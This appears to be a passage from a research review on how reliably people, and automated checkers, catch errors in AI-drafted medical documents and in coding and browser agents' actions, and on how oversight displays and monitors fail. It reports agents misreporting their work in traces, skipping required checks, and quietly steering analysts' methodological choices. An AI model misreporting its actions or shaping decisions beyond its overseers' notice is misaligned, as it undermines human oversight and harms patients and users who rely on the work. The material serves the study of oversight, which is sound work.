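Biro and colleagues suspect the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. That is plausible, but they did not vary the share of wrong drafts to test it. They also had no doctors answer the same messages without AI, so the experiment can't show how many of the misses the drafts caused.

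### How a draft shapes the edited reply

An older study, *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), did compare edited drafts with replies that doctors wrote themselves. In 2023, six cancer doctors answered messages from invented patients, first unaided and then by editing drafts from GPT-4. The unaided replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160.

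The researchers sorted the content of all the replies into ten categories. The mix in the edited replies did not differ significantly from that in the drafts, but it differed clearly from that in the replies doctors had written unaided. The drafts contained more education and self-care advice than the doctors' unaided replies, and less often included instructions to come in or an explanation of what the doctor would do next. Agreement between doctors about the content rose from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

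Chen and colleagues thought the doctors might have adopted the model's assessment rather than just using it to phrase their own. Part of the effect could have a more innocent cause, since two doctors who start from the same 169-word draft will tend to send similar replies, and a doctor who would normally write two sentences may be glad to keep some extra advice. The weaker emphasis on coming in is the worrying part, because most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was or failed to convey it.

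In 11 of 156 assessments, the doctors judged that the draft could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and in one that it could cause death. These figures include only dangers the doctors noticed. The article doesn't report how many of the dangerous drafts they corrected, so it provides no detection rate.

Drafts of medical notes have a similar influence. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency doctors in Seoul wrote notes by hand and then edited AI drafts for the same patients. On a 0-to-1 measure of shared wording, the edited notes scored 0.83 against the drafts and 0.69 against the doctors' own earlier notes. The exception was one doctor whose edited notes were about as close to the handwritten ones as to the drafts.

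### Drafts in working inboxes

Doctors in these experiments had to work from the drafts, but at work they can ignore them and mostly do. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks in 2023. Each message with a draft had one button to start with the draft and another to start with a blank reply. The average clinician chose the draft for 20% of the replies where one was available. Use ranged from 11% among primary care nurses to 44% among pharmacists. Clinicians with many messages seem to have used drafts less, since across all replies that had a draft, only about 14% were started from it.

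The drafts saved no measurable time. Clinicians took an average of 260 seconds to read and answer a message before the trial and 268 seconds during it, a difference that could easily have been chance. Yet the 73 who completed surveys before and after reported that their mental workload fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale. The trial had no comparison group, and clinicians who liked the tool may have been more willing to answer the second survey.

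Other hospitals have had similar experiences. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found rates of use from 12% to 36% in live systems. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* found that access to drafts at the University of California, San Diego, was associated with longer reading times, longer replies and no change in the time taken to reply. Researchers at New York University found a saving of about 7%, or 20 seconds a message, though TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* notes that reviewing and editing might offset it. Longer reading could be a good sign if doctors spend the time checking the draft against the message, but they may just have had more text to read.

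Low use of the drafts probably protects some patients, because a discarded draft can do little harm. However, Garcia and colleagues recorded which button clinicians pressed, but not whether the draft was right. A doctor may start with a blank reply because the draft is dangerous or too long, or out of habit.

Clinicians in live systems also seem to edit more than those in Biro's experiment. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes a near-universal need to edit drafts before sending them. In one hospital system that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. If that is a share of all drafts, and clinicians used about 17.5% of them, roughly one in seven of the drafts they used had little or no editing.

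Clinicians make many of these edits for reasons other than correcting errors. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery, and found that they mainly adapted generic answers to local practice and to what their patients expected. The doctors sometimes edited the text themselves and sometimes told the model how to revise it. Instructing the model took less effort but introduced errors, so a doctor who works that way has to check the revised version as well as the first draft.

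### Questions that the drafts leave out

A reply to a patient often has to begin with a question. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and had constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require changes to her diet, while the doctor asked whether she could be pregnant.

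The example comes from Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*. They collected 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at a large rural health system, used 144,000 of them to train models, and drew on the rest to build three test sets with 700 messages in total. They then compared AI drafts with clinicians' replies to the same messages. The table shows how many replies contained each kind of content, with averages for three small language models before and after training on what good replies contain:

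| Content | Clinicians | Models before training | Models after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medicines | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% | 31% |

Before training, the models almost always went straight to an assessment and a plan. If a doctor approves such a draft, nobody asks the missing question, and the error is in gathering information even though the software only took over the writing. No clinician in the study reviewed a draft, so it is unknown whether questions are missed more often with drafts than without them. The figures may exaggerate how many questions doctors normally ask, because for two of the three test sets, paid clinicians wrote the replies using a list of recommended themes, two of which were questions.

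To estimate editing effort, Seegmiller and colleagues split each clinician's reply into sentences and had a language model look for matching content in the draft. The clinician would have to add any sentences in the reply that had no match in the draft, and delete any draft text that had no match in the reply. The score combines these additions and deletions, and ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a complete match. The best drafts scored about 0.26, which the researchers interpret as saving about a quarter of the edits.

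One clinician's reply, treated as a draft for another clinician, scored 0.24. Both were answering the same message, and presumably most of the clinicians answered acceptably, so a low score doesn't mean that a draft is wrong. A wrong draft could also score high if it matched the clinician's past reply except for giving a dose of 50 mg instead of 5 mg, or if it repeated a mistake in that reply. Above all, the score predicts what a clinician would have to change, not what clinicians do change when they review a wrong draft. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) likewise calls counts of edited text superficial and proposes classifying the errors.

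The hospital's doctors replied to patients as usual, and the researchers generated these drafts for comparison. The hospital did not send patients any of the drafts, although Dartmouth's account suggests it did.

Newer models write drafts that clinicians like better. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing where each reply came from. Drafts from the record system's built-in tool scored 2.95 out of 5 for quality, and drafts from systems using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also expected the newer drafts to need much less editing, but the study measured neither editing time nor safety.

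### Notes written by AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record. Because the doctor was in the room, false statements should be easier to spot than in a reply about a patient they may hardly remember. Omissions are harder to spot because nothing in the note shows that a fact is missing.

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked doctors at the University of California, Davis, to assess AI-drafted notes from their own consultations, typically about four hours later. The doctors reported missing information in 18% of the 356 drafts, invented information in 11.5%, and real but inaccurate or misattributed information in 9.3%. About 5% of the drafts contained an error that could have caused serious harm. One included an instruction for the patient to start aspirin for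 ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed, and another left out a scan that the doctor had discussed.

The doctors noticed these errors when asked to look for them, so this evidence doesn't show what share of all errors doctors catch. For ordinary use, the researchers had only a count of edited words. In 960 notes, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of the notes unedited. About a third of the assessed drafts had some error. If the unedited notes had errors at the same rate, about 5% of all notes would have entered the record with an error and no edits. The true figure is probably lower, since doctors have more reason to leave a good draft alone.

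An independent search for errors produced similar results. *One note in three* (2026) tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations and verified at least one failure in 31% of the 565 notes. The figure falls to 25% without invented dates and identity details, which a real patient record would have supplied. Two of the three products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. The count covers unedited drafts, so it also doesn't show how many of the failures doctors would have corrected.

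*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians frequently revise names, drug doses and test details. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both figures are shares of notes, review removed these errors from nearly nine in ten of the affected notes. The result may not apply to notes drafted by language models, because their mistakes usually read smoothly, whereas speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context.

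Missing information deserves more attention than it gets in this kind of evidence. It made up 54% to 86% of all errors in scribes' notes in three published audits cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). Fox and colleagues also tested eight versions of an AI checker on pairs of notes, one sound and one flawed. The checkers gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when it contained added or altered information, but in only 50% to 63% when it was missing a fact. Guessing would give 50%.

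The model checked notes better when it first listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note. But the best version found only 37% of the notes with a missing fact, and it wrongly flagged 6% of sound notes. A similar list might help doctors by giving them specific facts to look for, but the study did not test that.

Fox and colleagues suggest that only machines have this blind spot, because the doctors in Biro's experiment caught missing information about as often as factual errors. This evidence is weak because the experiment had only four errors, and the doctors could still read the symptoms that the drafts did not address in the patient's message. But a fact missing from a visit note may exist only in a recording and in the doctor's memory.

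### Discharge notes and summaries

The next doctor to treat a patient after a hospital stay relies on the discharge summary. The study in Seoul is unusual because the researchers audited AI drafts of these summaries for errors and then checked what doctors had done about one of the errors. In 50 drafts, they found six cases of missing information and one fabrication, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed the fabrication, and the least experienced left it in.

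The detection rate was 83%, but this comes from six doctors and a single error. The doctors had also written notes about the same patients by hand in a session that ended only an hour earlier, so they were more likely than usual to know that there was no splint. This familiarity may also explain part of the fall in median time, from 69.5 seconds by hand to 32 seconds with a draft.

For the six cases of missing information, Song and colleagues looked at the handwritten notes instead of the edited ones. The doctors had left out the same items 58% of the time, which suggests that many of the items didn't matter much. But this comparison doesn't show how often doctors added missing information to a draft.

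Studies more often have experts rate the finished documents. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, did so in a small randomised trial in Kyoto, where 17 eye doctors wrote documents about six invented patients, either by hand or from AI drafts. Its results look quite different from those in Seoul:

| Expert rating | Unedited draft | Edited draft | Written by hand |
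|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, correctness (1 to 5) | 4.45 | 4.38 | 4.20 |
| Seoul, completeness (1 to 5) | 4.34 | 4.23 | 4.03 |
| Kyoto, discharge summaries (0 to 10) | 6.0 | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| Kyoto, referral letters (0 to 10) | 5.3 | 8.0 | 6.8 |

In Kyoto, the drafts were worse than the doctors' own documents before editing and better afterward. In Seoul, the drafts were already better than the handwritten notes, and editing made them more concise but slightly less correct and complete. The most likely explanation is that editing helps most when a draft has obvious faults. But the Seoul difference is small, and it disappeared when the researchers counted only each rater's first look at a case. Raters also agreed only weakly about correctness.

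Average ratings also hide rare errors. A doctor could improve the wording of 50 summaries and miss one wrong drug, and the average would still go up. Edit counts have the same weakness. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, doctors asked to bring summaries up to a quality standard edited 31.5% of the AI-written text and 44.8% of the text written by other doctors. The study concludes that the AI summaries were better. That may well be true, but doctors would also make fewer edits if the AI's errors were harder to see.

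The kinds of error in these documents give some reason for concern. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, from a Japanese hospital, classified 19 false statements in AI-assisted summaries. Twelve presented old information as current, such as an earlier measurement of how much help the patient needed. An old measurement looks normal, so a reviewer can find the error only by checking when the measurement was taken.

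These detection rates, where the researchers measured them at all, depend heavily on the type of error:

| Study | Drafts | False statements caught | Missing information caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Replies to patients | 25% to 35% for each of two errors | 25% to 35% for each of two errors |
| Taylor and colleagues | Visit notes | Not measured | Not measured |
| Song and colleagues | Emergency discharge notes | 83% for one error | Not measured |
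| Takayama and colleagues | Discharge documents | Not measured | Not measured |

The table counts the overlooked blood clot and ketoacidosis as missing information because those drafts lacked a warning to seek urgent care. The gap between the two rates for false statements is probably due more to the particular errors than to the difference between messages and notes. Doctors who had just read about a patient could recognise a made-up splint at once, but they could spot outdated vaccine advice only if they knew the current guidance.

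### Orders

No published study appears to have measured how often clinicians catch errors in AI-drafted orders, although orders are the drafts for which that rate would be most useful. A wrong sentence in a note does harm only if someone later relies on it. But once a doctor approves an order, a pharmacist may prepare the drug and a nurse may give it within the hour, and both will tend to treat the approval as evidence that the order is right.

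The closest research uses machines as the reviewers. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took records of AI agents correctly completing tasks in a simulated patient record system and introduced eight kinds of error, producing 416 faulty records for six language models to judge. The models had the most difficulty detecting misreported clinical values, and showing them the agent's reasoning lowered detection of those errors by 18 percentage points. Plausible explanations may have made the models less likely to flag errors, as fluent explanations sometimes do with people. A model specialised in medicine was the only one to miss dangerous overdoses.

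In 38 of the records, the agent had skipped a laboratory check it should have made first. The test's original automatic grader accepted all 38. A reviewer who sees only the order can't detect this kind of error, because an order for potassium, for example, can look normal even if nobody has checked the patient's latest potassium level. Combining the language models with a program that applied fixed rules to the full patient record caught 97% of the planted errors. Such rules cover only dangers that someone has anticipated, and the researcher who planted these errors knew what they were.

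Evidence about orders that people enter themselves can't show how well clinicians check AI-drafted ones. Staff at two Australian children's hospitals detected only 26% of potentially serious prescribing errors, but a doctor had chosen the drug and dose before anyone checked them. With a drafted order, the doctor's approval may be the first time a person considers either. However, a doctor may check a machine's choice more carefully than their own.

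An experiment with invented patients could settle this fairly cheaply. Some doctors would review drafted orders containing deliberate errors, such as a wrong dose, a missing blood test or a missing necessary drug, and others would write orders for the same patients from scratch. The researchers would also have to count how often reviewers changed correct orders to incorrect ones, which none of the studies of messages and notes reported.

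## Experiments in which people check an AI agent's work

A coding agent's command, like a drafted medical order, can take effect as soon as a person approves it. In an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, Anthropic measured how often people stop a dangerous command. Each tester saw one clearly dangerous command partway through a session with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The experiment changed only the text of the permission prompt, so approving the command did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about what they approved.

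### One dangerous command per session

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The automated check that Anthropic has begun to use in place of the prompts blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published counts also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

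Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, barely more than the check alone. The check let through 116 dangerous commands, and testers refused only six of these (5%), compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. The commands that the check missed were apparently also harder for people to recognise. A person who saw only one or two prompts a day might read them more carefully, though.

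Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, though testers who had seen dozens of harmless prompts also had some reason to think the agent was safe. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start.

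Rarity alone probably doesn't explain why the testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for tools in pictures missed 30% of them when only one picture in a hundred contained one. Unlike those people, the testers had a coding job to do, and nobody had told them to look for anything.

The artificial setting could have biased the result either way. The testers had less reason to be careful than a programmer at work, because none of their own work was at risk, but people who know someone is evaluating them may be more careful than usual. The commands were also meant to be obvious, and people would presumably catch fewer subtle ones.

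With so many testers, the 13.6% average is precise to within about two percentage points. But because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the experiment can't show whether a few careful people would catch nearly all such commands or whether everyone catches one occasionally. A company trying to pick good reviewers would need to know which is true.

More seriously, the comparison gives no false rejection rate for either the testers or the check. In a session where an agent runs 100 commands, one of them dangerous, a check that wrongly blocks 5% of the safe commands would interrupt the work about five times, while a rate of 0.5% would mean about one interruption every two sessions.

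The testers' own figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often they refused safe commands. Users in ordinary work refuse about 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused safe commands at about that rate, they could tell dangerous commands from safe ones to some extent early in a session, but hardly at all after 50 prompts.

Anthropic was testing its own product. It also decided what counted as clearly dangerous, and it had designed the check to block destructive and irreversible actions. These choices can't easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but they could have widened it. The human rate does depend on the set-up, since participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* refused at least a third of the overreaching actions.

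### Errors in an agent's finished answers

People who leave an agent to work alone have to judge its answer when they return. They usually have a trace, a record of the agent's steps in text and screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people use traces to find mistakes. They ran three studies using Magentic-UI, a system whose agent works in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

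In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The researchers planted no errors, because the agent made enough of its own. Among the attempts that finished, the final result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations.

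In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the trace recorded three items added to the cart. The participant read this and believed it, but the agent had added only two.

Some participants also saw warning signs and ignored them. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. That comes close to automation bias, since the participant had noticed the evidence. It may also have been sensible to save the effort, because the participant had no real tickets to buy.

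The participants found the traces long and repetitive, so for the second study the researchers prepared three shorter summaries. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps. The second was a written explanation with links to screenshots. The third was a checklist of what a correct answer required, together with the assumptions the agent had made. Participants then judged finished answers, two wrong and one right for each kind of summary:

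| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Explanation with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The checklist looks best, but the researchers used different questions with each summary, so the checklist's questions may have been easier to judge. Participants also spent more time on them. Participants' comments suggest a reason for the flowchart's poor result. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. An agent can visit the right website, open the right page and still copy the wrong number, and the flowchart will look the same as if it had copied the right one.

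### A faster display that caught no more errors

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full trace. Clicking a requirement brought up the passage and screenshot that supported it, and a coloured mark showed whether the agent had met it. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with the new display and four with the standard one. Half the answers were wrong.

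Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages make it possible to work out where those two came from:

| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
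| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The detection rate was 54% with both displays. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from fewer false rejections. Participants who caught an error did so about 40 seconds sooner with the new display, although with so few people this could have been chance.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the standard display, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less confident than people who accepted a right one, so a team could have used low confidence as a signal to check again. With the new display, that signal disappeared because people were about equally confident whether the answer they accepted was right or wrong. However, these figures come from only 11 wrong acceptances with each display, and the increase in confidence was barely distinguishable from chance.

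According to Lijo's model of checking, making work easier to check should leave fewer errors in it and save time. The new display may have saved time, but it left just as many errors, possibly because the checklist was based on the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display gave it a green tick, so the agent's claims were quicker to read but false claims were no easier to detect.

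Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text beside it, and missed an error elsewhere. They could use a web browser without restrictions, so many redid the task themselves. This may have hidden a difference between the displays, and several participants said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life.

A display can also leave out what the agent didn't do. Participants wanted to know which sources the agent had not looked at, and one said they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete. Errors from an incomplete search resemble the missing facts in AI-drafted medical notes.

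### Chat logs and workflow diagrams

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that makes some omissions visible. The software turns the record of a finished task into a diagram, with boxes for the steps and lines showing where the data went. Users can open a box to see the step's input and output, and they can rerun the step.

Twenty people who used AI agents at least weekly reviewed an agent's finished work on office tasks. In some sessions they had only a chat window with the instructions, a list of completed steps and the output, and in others they also had the diagram. Each person reviewed two or three tasks and used both displays. They correctly judged whether the agent had completed the task in 7 of 23 sessions with the chat alone and 15 of 23 with the diagram.

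All the tasks contained an error. In two of them, the agent had failed to do what it was told. In the other two, the agent had followed its instructions, but the instructions were wrong. The diagram helped much more with some errors than with others:

| Error | Caught with chat alone | Caught with diagram |
|---|---|---|
| The agent took a fictional place in a job applicant's CV to be in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
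| The instructions swapped the destinations of two groups of news articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The instructions left out a separate sheet for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent added old customer reviews again along with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The swapped articles and the missing sheet both changed the shape of the diagram. One participant saw branches leading to the first and second sheets and realised there should have been a third. To find the same mistake in the chat, participants had to remember what the task required and notice that part of it was missing.

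The diagram showed no sign of the fictional place, because the agent had carried out every step in the right order. A reviewer had to read the CV and doubt the address to catch this error. One participant who missed it saw three CVs in the folder and three rows in the finished spreadsheet, and assumed the work was correct.

The repeated reviews were the hardest to find. The agent had read the list of existing reviews but never used it to filter the new batch, so the diagram lacked a line between two boxes. Most people overlooked this even with the diagram, so a missing line is apparently much harder to see than a missing branch.

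These results are compatible with the flowchart's poor performance in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, because the tasks and comparison displays differed. Their participants judged answers to factual questions, where a sensible series of steps could end in a wrong fact. Wu and colleagues used office tasks in which some of the errors were in the steps. The chat window also showed much less than Magentic-UI's full trace, so the diagram could add more information.

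The two tasks with faulty instructions are particularly relevant to where errors occur when a machine takes over the work, because the agent did as it was told and the mistake came from the step left to people, writing the instructions. Participants caught these errors in 5 of 12 sessions with the chat and in 10 of 11 with the diagram. However, they had not written the instructions themselves, and someone who had forgotten to include the third sheet might not notice its absence in the diagram either.

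Wu and colleagues also watched how participants checked the agent's work. Participants judged the task correctly in 17 of the 23 sessions in which they compared sources with one another, such as the instructions and the output, but in only five of the other 23. Those who looked only at the output were right in one session out of ten, and both people who relied on the diagram alone were wrong.

Telling reviewers to always compare sources is probably good advice, but participants chose how to check, so the results don't show that comparing sources causes people to find more errors. More careful people may do both, and a person who has already spotted something odd will naturally look elsewhere to confirm it.

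Every task contained an error, so the study could not measure how often people rejected correct work. A diagram with many boxes could make people more suspicious of correct work too, and in this study that would have looked like better checking. Including a few tasks that the agent had completed correctly would have shown whether this happened.

### Finished work that its authors did not understand

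In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched people direct an agent from start to finish, whereas participants in the studies of displays reviewed work after the agent had finished. The 20 participants, who were designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company, thought aloud as they worked. They had 30 minutes for a task that the company had once given job applicants several days to do.

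The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. Participants were told in the written brief that the data did not record who had left, so they had to construct a substitute. In trial runs, an agent given only the brief made a mistake by default that data scientists call label leakage. It might, for example, label people as leavers because they worked long hours, and then use working hours to predict who would leave. The model would appear more than 90% accurate, but it would only be recovering the rule the agent had made up.

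Fifteen participants produced a notebook (a document that combines code, results and explanation) with a working model. Eleven of these models had label leakage, and none of the participants who produced them noticed. Expertise offered limited protection, since the leakage appeared in the work of four of the six experts and seven of the nine novices. The two participants who recognised or deliberately avoided it were both data scientists.

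People who left more of the work to the agent tended to produce more complete notebooks but understand their own work less well. The researchers rated how much control each person kept, and this rating had a correlation of −0.59 with how complete the notebook was and 0.73 with how well the person understood their work. Two designers handed in notebooks that met every requirement for completeness, but couldn't explain how their models worked or point out that the data lacked a record of who had left.

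Ma and colleagues also write that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker. The 13 participants who let the agent decide how to carry out the analysis scored an average of 52% for validity, and the six who steered it themselves scored 62%. People who understood their work well averaged 62%, and those who did not averaged 51%, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

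The scoring may also have favoured people who delegated less. Graders skipped validity questions that didn't apply, so someone who never trained a model couldn't lose points for label leakage. Participants who steered the agent themselves completed only 27% of the task on average, compared with 68% for those who left the method to the agent. Some of those who steered may have avoided the main error only because they ran out of time.

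The time limit probably explains much of the conflict between finishing and understanding. With several days, participants could have let the agent produce a first version and then gone through it line by line. Participants also chose their own way of working. Novices delegated more than experts, so their lack of understanding may have come partly from knowing less to begin with.

Two participants had agents do the checking, and both ended up with complete notebooks that still contained the label leakage. One had several agents criticise each other's work, and the other asked the agent whether the notebook met all the requirements. That question was unlikely to reveal the leakage, because a notebook with label leakage can still include every required part.

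Participants then reviewed a flawed plan and a flawed notebook without any AI. They still missed errors, which shows that some of the weakness had little to do with relying on an agent. About 70% noticed that the analysis wrongly excluded people who did not use a certain product, an exclusion the text stated openly. Nobody noticed that the notebook drew a conclusion from a correlation of −0.005, which is practically zero. To catch this, they had to compare a sentence with the number behind it. The same habit of comparing claims with evidence separated successful from unsuccessful reviews in the experiment with workflow diagrams.

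People's accounts of how closely they supervise agents were unreliable. Before the session, participants rated how much control they normally keep. Seven of the 12 novices then kept less than they had reported, and none kept more. Participants who trusted AI more at the start were much more confident in their finished work, although graders rated it no higher. Employees may therefore overstate how much they check their agents' work when a manager asks.

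### Influence where neither choice is wrong

Many decisions in a data analysis have more than one reasonable answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) examined whether experts make these decisions themselves when they work with an agent. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code to assess whether a fictional farming cooperative's advice programme had raised productivity, and whether the cooperative should extend it.

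Each analyst had to make four decisions about method: how to measure crop yield, how to compare farms, which farms to include and how to weight the data. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes the first as a choice between yield per hectare and yield relative to operating costs. For each decision, without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent was instructed to argue honestly for that option and to give it up if the evidence pointed the other way.

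Analysts chose the option their agent favoured in 86% of these decisions. A coin flip had chosen the agent's side, so they would have agreed with it about half the time if it had made no difference. An analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose a method when the agent argued for it than when the agent argued for the alternative. Agreement was lowest on which farms to include (81%) and highest on how to measure productivity (92%), according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian news report.

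Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent gave its view. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with them. These analysts already had an opinion, so they were not simply taking the first sensible suggestion. The 6% is how often people changed their minds when the agent had not argued against them, so the agent's arguments account for most of the switching.

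The 86% measures influence rather than missed errors, because neither option was wrong and the analysts had no error to detect. It therefore can't be compared with the 13.6% of testers who refused a dangerous command. Nor is it clear evidence of automation bias. As TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out, someone who follows a convincing and methodologically sound argument has not necessarily given up their own judgement. A persuasive colleague might have had the same effect, as the experiment with radiologists and wrong advice suggests, but the researchers did not test this.

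The researchers also made the agents' preferences strong so that they could measure the effect. An agent in ordinary use may mention both options or have no firm preference, and would then have less influence.

The agents had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Of the analysts whose agent favoured extending the programme to all farms, 54% recommended this, compared with 36% of those whose agent favoured the alternative. In the main analysis, the agents' effect was 17 percentage points (one-sided *p* = 0.069), so it could have been chance. By this stage the analysts had an estimate of the programme's effect and a threshold it had to reach, which made them harder to persuade.

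However, the estimate depended on the earlier decisions. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin), the research paper behind Anthropic's article, reports an exploratory analysis that tried to predict the recommendations from only the agents' randomly assigned preferences about method. It correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. An analyst could therefore resist the agent's advice at the end and still reach a conclusion that the agent had shaped much earlier.

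When the analysts explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's, yet the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced the others. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. In either case, a manager who read the explanations would have been unlikely to learn that a coin flip had influenced the choice of method.

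This may not matter much for a single analysis, since either method was acceptable. It matters more if many teams use the same model. Analysts who work independently will choose different methods, and if their results disagree, that can show that a conclusion depends on the method. If one model leads them all to choose the same method, their results may agree for that reason alone, and readers could mistake the agreement for confirmation.

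The study also contains a hint that agents prevent errors. Another 11 analysts chose to work without AI. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used an agent. The group without AI also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes compared with 65. But these analysts had selected themselves and were less experienced on average, so they might have made more errors even with an agent. To find out whether the agent reduced errors, the researchers would have had to assign analysts at random to work with or without one.

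## Usage records from deployed AI agents

The people in these experiments worked on tasks that researchers had set. Companies that run coding agents also have records of people using the agents on their own projects.

### Prompts approved and plans rejected

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of plans. A plan is an outline that the agent presents for approval before it starts work. Anthropic suggests that many users click through prompts by reflex and examine plans more closely, but the gap could have other explanations.

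Plans probably contain more to object to than prompts, because a plan covers many decisions and a prompt covers only one action. If users objected to 3% of decisions and each plan contained 16 independent ones, they would object to something in 39% of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶), even if they read plans no more carefully than prompts.

Missing an error in a plan also matters more. A user who approves a poor plan may lose an hour of work, whereas most single commands are harmless. In Lijo's model, higher error rates and more harmful misses both justify more checking, so the gap could reflect a sensible use of time.

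Plans may also be easier to judge than commands. Users know what they want built and can compare it with a plan in plain English, but they may not know what a long command will delete. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) lists both fatigue and lack of expertise as reasons people approve commands they don't fully understand.

The records can't separate these explanations because they don't show which plans and commands were wrong. Some users may have rejected a good plan because they had changed their minds. Researchers could plant the same mistake in a plan for some users and in a command for others, and compare how often each group caught it.

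Even an attentive reviewer would approve nearly everything if nearly all requests were safe. Trębacz and colleagues describe an automated reviewer that isn't subject to approval fatigue. It reviews actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 ran inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent needs no approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720, or 99%.

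### Rules that stop the prompts

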